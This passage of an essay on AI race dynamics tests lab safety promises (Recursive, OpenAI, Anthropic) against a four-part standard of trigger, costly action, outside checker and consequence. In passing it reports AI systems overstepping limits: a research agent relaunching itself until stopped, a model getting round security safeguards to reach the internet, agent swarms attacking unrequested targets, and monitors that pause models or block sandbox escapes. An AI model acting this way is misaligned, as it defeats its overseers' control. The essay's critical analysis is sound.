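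In June 2026, a group of British experts made a similar point in essays published through a Cambridge University project. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they worry less about whether "arms race" is an accurate description than that using it could create such a race by narrowing the choices politicians consider.

Conitzer's game with two equilibria shows how this could happen. With r = 3/2 and no added risk from a second process, each player should start only if they think the other is more than one-third likely to start. Suppose both put that probability at 25%, so neither starts. If speeches and advertisements then persuade both that it is 40%, both will start, even though the technology, its benefits and its dangers have not changed.

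In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, the same speeches would change nothing, because both players would have started anyway. Calling AI a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore implies that reassurance is useless, which may discourage people from trying it.

A careful laboratory can choose how to describe itself, even though it can't control what its rivals believe. Recursive gave its competitors a reason to hurry by advertising the fastest path to superintelligence.

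## What advocates and laboratories have committed themselves to

A laboratory that calls itself careful could also promise to slow down or stop under conditions it names in advance, and let somebody else check. Such promises would be evidence for step 3 of the "better us than others" argument, but critics complain that people who use the argument seldom make them.

### What makes a promise binding

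Business loans often contain promises of the right kind. A company might agree to stop paying dividends if its debts exceed four times its yearly profit. An auditor checks the accounts, and if the company pays a dividend anyway, the bank can demand repayment of the loan. This promise has a trigger, an action the company would rather avoid, an outside checker and a consequence for breach.

A safety promise needs a trigger, a demanding action, an outside checker and a consequence for breaking it. Without a trigger, a developer can always say that the time to act hasn't come. If the action isn't demanding, careless developers will promise it as readily as careful ones. Without an outside checker, outsiders can't tell whether the developer kept its word. Without a consequence, the developer may break the promise when keeping it becomes difficult.

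A binding promise is much better evidence that a laboratory is careful than the laboratory's claim to be. Suppose that 80% of careful laboratories would sign a binding promise to stop in some situation, but only 20% of careless ones would. An outsider who thought a laboratory was equally likely to be careful or careless should become 80% confident that it is careful once it signs.

The consequence also has to be large enough. A fine deters a company from breaking a promise only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than the company would gain. If releasing a model early is worth $500 million and the chance of getting caught is 50%, the fine must exceed $1 billion. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can change its framework if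 it publishes the new version and explains the change. The requirement covers only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it would not apply to a start-up with no product, such as Recursive at its launch.

### What open-endedness researchers have promised

In his 2019 paper, Clune wrote that each AI-GA scientist "must take precautions" so that the research is safe and any AI it produces has values aligned with ours. He did not specify the precautions or describe a result that should make a scientist stop. That was understandable when very few people worked on AI-GAs and nobody was close to succeeding.

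In his 2026 essay, Clune promises that Recursive will "prioritize safety and alignment" and scale up those efforts "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. The essay doesn't specify what would trigger an increase, which leaves the company to decide what is needed. It also doesn't name any sacrifice the company would make, any outside check, or any consequence for breaking the promise. A personal essay is not the natural place for a detailed policy, and a company can publish one elsewhere, but on its own this promise gives outsiders little more than Clune's word.

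Recursive can make firmer commitments when it needs something from another company. In July it signed a $410 million, multi-year deal for computing power with Amazon's cloud business. Its automated research system has set records on three public benchmarks, so outsiders can measure its technical progress, but they have no comparable way to measure whether safety is getting priority.

The *Darwin Godel Machine* paper describes much more specific safeguards. The team ran the agents in isolation, limited their network access, let them change only their own code and the code used to evaluate them, and kept an archive so it could undo any change. It did not use the resulting agents on real software projects. It also planned to omit from the public release anything that would give agents more access to a computer than they needed.

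These are sensible precautions, and a published archive would let other people check some of them. But they applied to one experiment and don't commit the team to doing the same in future work. The same paper describes letting the system rewrite the training script of its underlying language model as an "exciting future direction", which would remove one of the limits that made the experiment safe.

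*Darwin Gödel Machine* appeared in May 2025. By March 2026, *Hyperagents* described a version that can also modify its own self-improvement mechanism. The researchers again used a sandbox and human oversight, but they warned that such safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as self-improving systems become more capable. A team could turn this warning into a good trigger for stopping by specifying what would indicate that its sandbox was no longer adequate, and promising to stop if it saw such a sign.

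The automated research system described in *The AI Scientist* ran with what its makers called minimal direct sandboxing. In one run it kept relaunching itself until someone intervened, and in another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The makers reported this openly, but two years later *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* still lists minimal direct sandboxing among the system's limitations. The accidents did little harm, so the team had no urgent reason to fix the problem, but the habit of running a system first and containing it later would be dangerous with a more capable one.

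The same group withdrew its accepted workshop paper, as it had decided to do in advance, and this may be the field's best example of a firm promise. The trigger was clear, the researchers gave something up, and the organisers could see whether they had followed through. The stakes were far lower than those of superintelligence, but the example shows that these researchers know how to make such a promise.

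Sheth and colleagues suggest several measures that a developer of open-ended AI could commit to. One is their cap on changes between successive creations, which they call a complexity budget. Another is layered oversight, in which lightweight automatic monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable supervisors, including people. They would also restrict actions with real consequences while oversight methods mature, and they accept looser limits for art or games than for science or robotics.

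Of these, a complexity budget is the closest to a trigger, since a developer could promise to halt a run whenever the next creation exceeded it. Sheth and colleagues don't propose a number, and choosing one would be hard because a small change to a program can have large effects. They demand that governments require audits, which would provide the outside checker that Clune's promise lacks.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

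In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building general AI before OpenAI did. It planned to settle the details case by case, and suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This promise fits the "better us than others" argument unusually well. Someone who joins a race only to make sure a careful developer wins has no reason to keep competing against an equally careful developer who is ahead. Clune's argument implies that Recursive would have no reason to keep competing in that situation either.

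The promise has not stopped OpenAI from competing with Anthropic, even though Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety and has said that AI is dramatically speeding up its research. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic isn't ahead, that it isn't careful enough, or that success is more than two years away. Only OpenAI judges these questions, so outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the promise or the promise doesn't apply yet.

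### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic came closer to a binding commitment with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic defined a series of capability levels and the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each. If it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. The policy therefore specified both a trigger and an action, and the action would be very costly for the company. Anthropic also promised to appoint an officer responsible for the policy, but that officer would be an employee, not an outside checker.

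In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company set its own level, and none faced a penalty for ignoring it.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. According to GovAI, it mainly justified the change by citing a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what all the leading developers do. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member compared the old policy to tying oneself to the mast. Unlike Odysseus, who had himself tied there to hear the Sirens safely and ordered his crew to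 ignore him if he begged to be untied, Anthropic had kept the power to release itself from its commitment.

Dropping the pledge openly was better than breaking it secretly. If Anthropic's leaders had already decided not to pause while rivals continued, keeping the pledge on paper would have misled people. The timing is still awkward, because Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that within the year Anthropic said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The old policy would not necessarily have required a pause at that point, since that would have depended on Anthropic's protections, but the company removed the pledge before this could be tested.

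If Anthropic had promised in 2023 to give twelve months' notice before weakening the policy in any way, the pledge to pause would have remained in force until February 2027.

### Pauses after accidents

In the summer of 2026 both companies slowed some of their work after their models misbehaved. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave its pretraining researchers security work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, so the condition applied to resuming work rather than to pausing it.

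Fortune (2026) describes an automatic pause at OpenAI. New monitoring tools alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and pause the model's activity if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. An automatic pause is harder for a company to excuse itself from than a written policy, although the company can still change the settings.

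Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, because an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Both companies have shown that they will stop some work after a serious scare. But waiting for a scare before stopping is a poor policy for the most dangerous systems, because the first accident might be too large to recover from.

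### The September and November essays

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

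Anthropic CEO Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with roughly the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever others did. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, the research organisation that later estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Letting evaluators in was the most useful promise Anthropic made in 2026, because their job includes checking whether the company keeps its other safety commitments, which makes those commitments worth more.

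Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. He said that no incident had prompted it, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin adds that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse, and that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

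The delay does roughly what the old policy promised to do, which was hold back the next model until its protections are good enough. Anthropic's leaders deserve some credit for this. Unlike under the old policy, though, they chose when to start the delay and will decide when the protections are good enough.

The other new measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may be lengthened. For a federal law, he proposes an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially.

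A 14-day wait sets Anthropic back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research m times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days costs

W × (1 − 1/m)

days of progress. If the new model speeds research up by a quarter (m = 1.25), a 14-day wait costs 2.8 days. If it doubles the speed, the cost is 7 days. For a 90-day wait the figures are 18 and 45 days. So the rule has the attractive property of slowing a company most when its new model is the biggest improvement.

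The wording leaves room for interpretation. Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier, and it is often unclear whether a project improves capabilities or safety, so somebody has to decide that too. Evaluators inside the company could question doubtful cases.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a fuller model of AI progress to estimate the effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait while AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60–90 day wait would delay them by about two months and 3.5–5 months respectively. The six-week pretraining delay would cause a delay of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue,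 though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are very uncertain.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. By Lifland's estimates, the wait by Amodei's company would add only a few weeks, and the law Amodei proposes would add only a few months.

The table applies the four-part standard to these promises and to Amodei's proposed law.

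| Promise or proposal | Trigger | Costly action | Outside checker | Consequence for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clune, 2019: take precautions | None | Unspecified | None | None |
| Clune, 2026: Recursive will prioritise safety | "As needed" | Unspecified | None named | None named |
| Sheth and colleagues: complexity budgets and audits | Yes, but no number | Slower search | Yes, if governments require audits | Left to governments |
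| OpenAI, 2018: assist a careful rival | Yes, but loose | Yes, very | None named | None named |
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026: pause without protections | Yes | Yes, very | Limited | Company could change the policy |
| Anthropic, September 2026: embedded evaluators | Always applies | Some loss of secrecy | Yes | Mainly embarrassment |
| Anthropic, November 2026: 14-day wait | Yes | Yes, but small | Yes, if the evaluators cover it | Mainly embarrassment |
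| Amodei's proposed law: 60–90 day wait | Yes | Yes, for every company | Yes | Government could block models |

Only the proposed law has all four parts, and Congress has not passed it. So the charge that advocates seldom bind themselves is largely right. It applies more strongly to Clune's promise than to Anthropic, which has involved outsiders and made some real sacrifices.

Even those costs may have been modest. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors seem to have thought he was giving up little.

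### The critics

The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) appeared on 18 November, shortly before Amodei announced the wait. It reports on a statement against Anthropic's work on RSI, signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker, Nobel laureates, and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, among others. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about RSI while describing it to investors as a competitive advantage. Anthony Aguirre, its chief executive, thinks Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing RSI and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too.

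The institute's best evidence is the abandoned pledge to pause. It also says that Anthropic removed key tripwires for RSI and refused to support a California safety bill until legislators had weakened it. Some of its other evidence is less persuasive. For example, it cites a 2023 investor presentation that mentioned an algorithm for "AI self-teaching" as a sign that Anthropic had been building towards RSI all along. The phrase probably referred to constitutional AI, a method Anthropic had already published, in which a model learns to criticise its own answers against written principles.

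Warning about a technology while building it isn't necessarily two-faced. Anthropic has said openly for years that it does both, and investors need to know about the risks as well as the advantages. Tegmark's criticism would be stronger if Anthropic had told investors that it would keep accelerating in a situation where it had told the public it would stop.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the promise is too small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he thinks 85 would have been a closer description of the proposal. Even if the wait stopped all progress for 14 days per generation of models, and the point of no return were six generations away,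 the total delay would be only 84 days.

Häggström also thinks that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. He supports what people in a recent debate have called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). A company that accepts that description of itself would find his principle hard to dispute. But Amodei thinks that Anthropic makes disaster less likely. If he is right, stopping would remove a source of safety as well as a source of danger. So the disagreement is mainly about step 4, whether Anthropic's presence makes the race better or worse, which a moral principle alone can't settle.

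### Why the laboratories won't stop alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That promise takes effect only if the company's leaders change their minds, which outsiders can't observe and the leaders have strong financial reasons to resist.

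His concern about authoritarian states is the inevitability argument applied to countries, as in Vance's remarks about China. Anthropic used the same argument about companies when it dropped its pledge, reasoning that no company can stop while competitors are "blazing ahead" without giving them the lead.

The argument has better support here than when a single researcher uses it, because the leading companies are close together. Amodei says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and Constantin notes that a day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. If a 60–90 day wait would set Anthropic back about two months, as Lifland's figures suggest, the company might lose much of whatever lead it has by adopting the wait alone.

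A promise with an exception for competitive pressure does little to restrain companies in a race. Competitors are nearly always close, so the exception nearly always applies, and every company can invoke it by citing the others.

Anthropic has also weakened the argument by its own conduct. Semafor reports that in February the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no single company could slow down without regulation. In November, Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks on its own. One company can evidently slow down by itself to some extent, and a well-funded one could probably do so for longer than six weeks.

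Amodei also says Anthropic would still have some influence if it fell behind. He describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it adopts good practices and others copy them. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Leading the industry makes it work better, he says, but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that a company that races to superintelligence in order to lead on safety encourages others to race as well as to copy its safety practices, which does more harm than good if those practices are inadequate.

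### "We stop if they stop"

The kind of conditional promise that Parfit suggested avoids the main difficulty, which is giving rivals the lead. Anthropic, for example, could promise to stop only if OpenAI and Google DeepMind did too. A company that refuses to make such an offer must have reasons for continuing other than competition, such as profit or the expected benefits of the technology. These may be good reasons, but the company should then defend its work on those grounds.

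Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so he might turn down a mutual halt even if every competitor accepted. His proposed law would, however, impose a slowdown on the whole industry.

Several recent proposals have this conditional form. Fudan University summarises a 2026 report in which Anthropic suggested that leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause frontier training. Clark describes a letter, signed by people from most of the major Western laboratories, that asks the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On the day of Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Because the leaders of two close rivals asked for limits on the same day, neither company can easily claim that the other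 would never accept one.

But offering terms is harder than asking for an agreement, because a useful conditional promise has to specify whose participation it requires, when it starts and how each side will know the others have complied.

A promise that applies only if every competitor joins commits a company to little, because it may never apply. If each of five competitors independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 33% (0.8^5), compared with 64% for just the two closest. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has this kind of condition. It takes effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later it still hasn't. But if only a few competitors have to join, the others are free to catch up, so the promise would need terms for when the companies may resume.

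If two laboratories each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep racing forever without breaking their word. They could avoid this by making each promise depend on the other's signature. For example, each could agree to stop on 1 March if the other had signed the same promise by 1 February.

Companies may also need government permission to coordinate, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei says some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. A government could help fairly easily by exempting safety agreements.

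International agreements also need a way to check compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries halt dangerous advances together while keeping access to current, safe applications. This would answer Amodei's worry about authoritarian states if each side could verify the other's compliance. Evaluators inside companies would help with verification, but China would have to admit them too.

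Lifland wants developers to move first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A developer that pauses first gives up research time even if the others refuse to stop, so a pause is better evidence of sincerity than saying "we stop if they stop". It also gives competitors something to respond to. Anthropic's delay could have served the same purpose if Amodei had offered to extend it for as long as OpenAI and Google DeepMind matched it, but he made the extension depend only on Anthropic's own progress.

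Conditional promises to stop therefore answer part of the inevitability argument. A laboratory that makes one accepts that it may be unable to stop the technology alone, but doesn't assume that its competitors would refuse to stop together. If enough of them accept, the technology was not inevitable on its current schedule. If they refuse, the laboratory has lost very little and has better evidence that the technology is inevitable.

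Recursive could make such a promise as easily as a larger company. It could promise to wait 60 days before using any new system to improve the next one, as long as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same. It could also ask METR or a similar group to check compliance.
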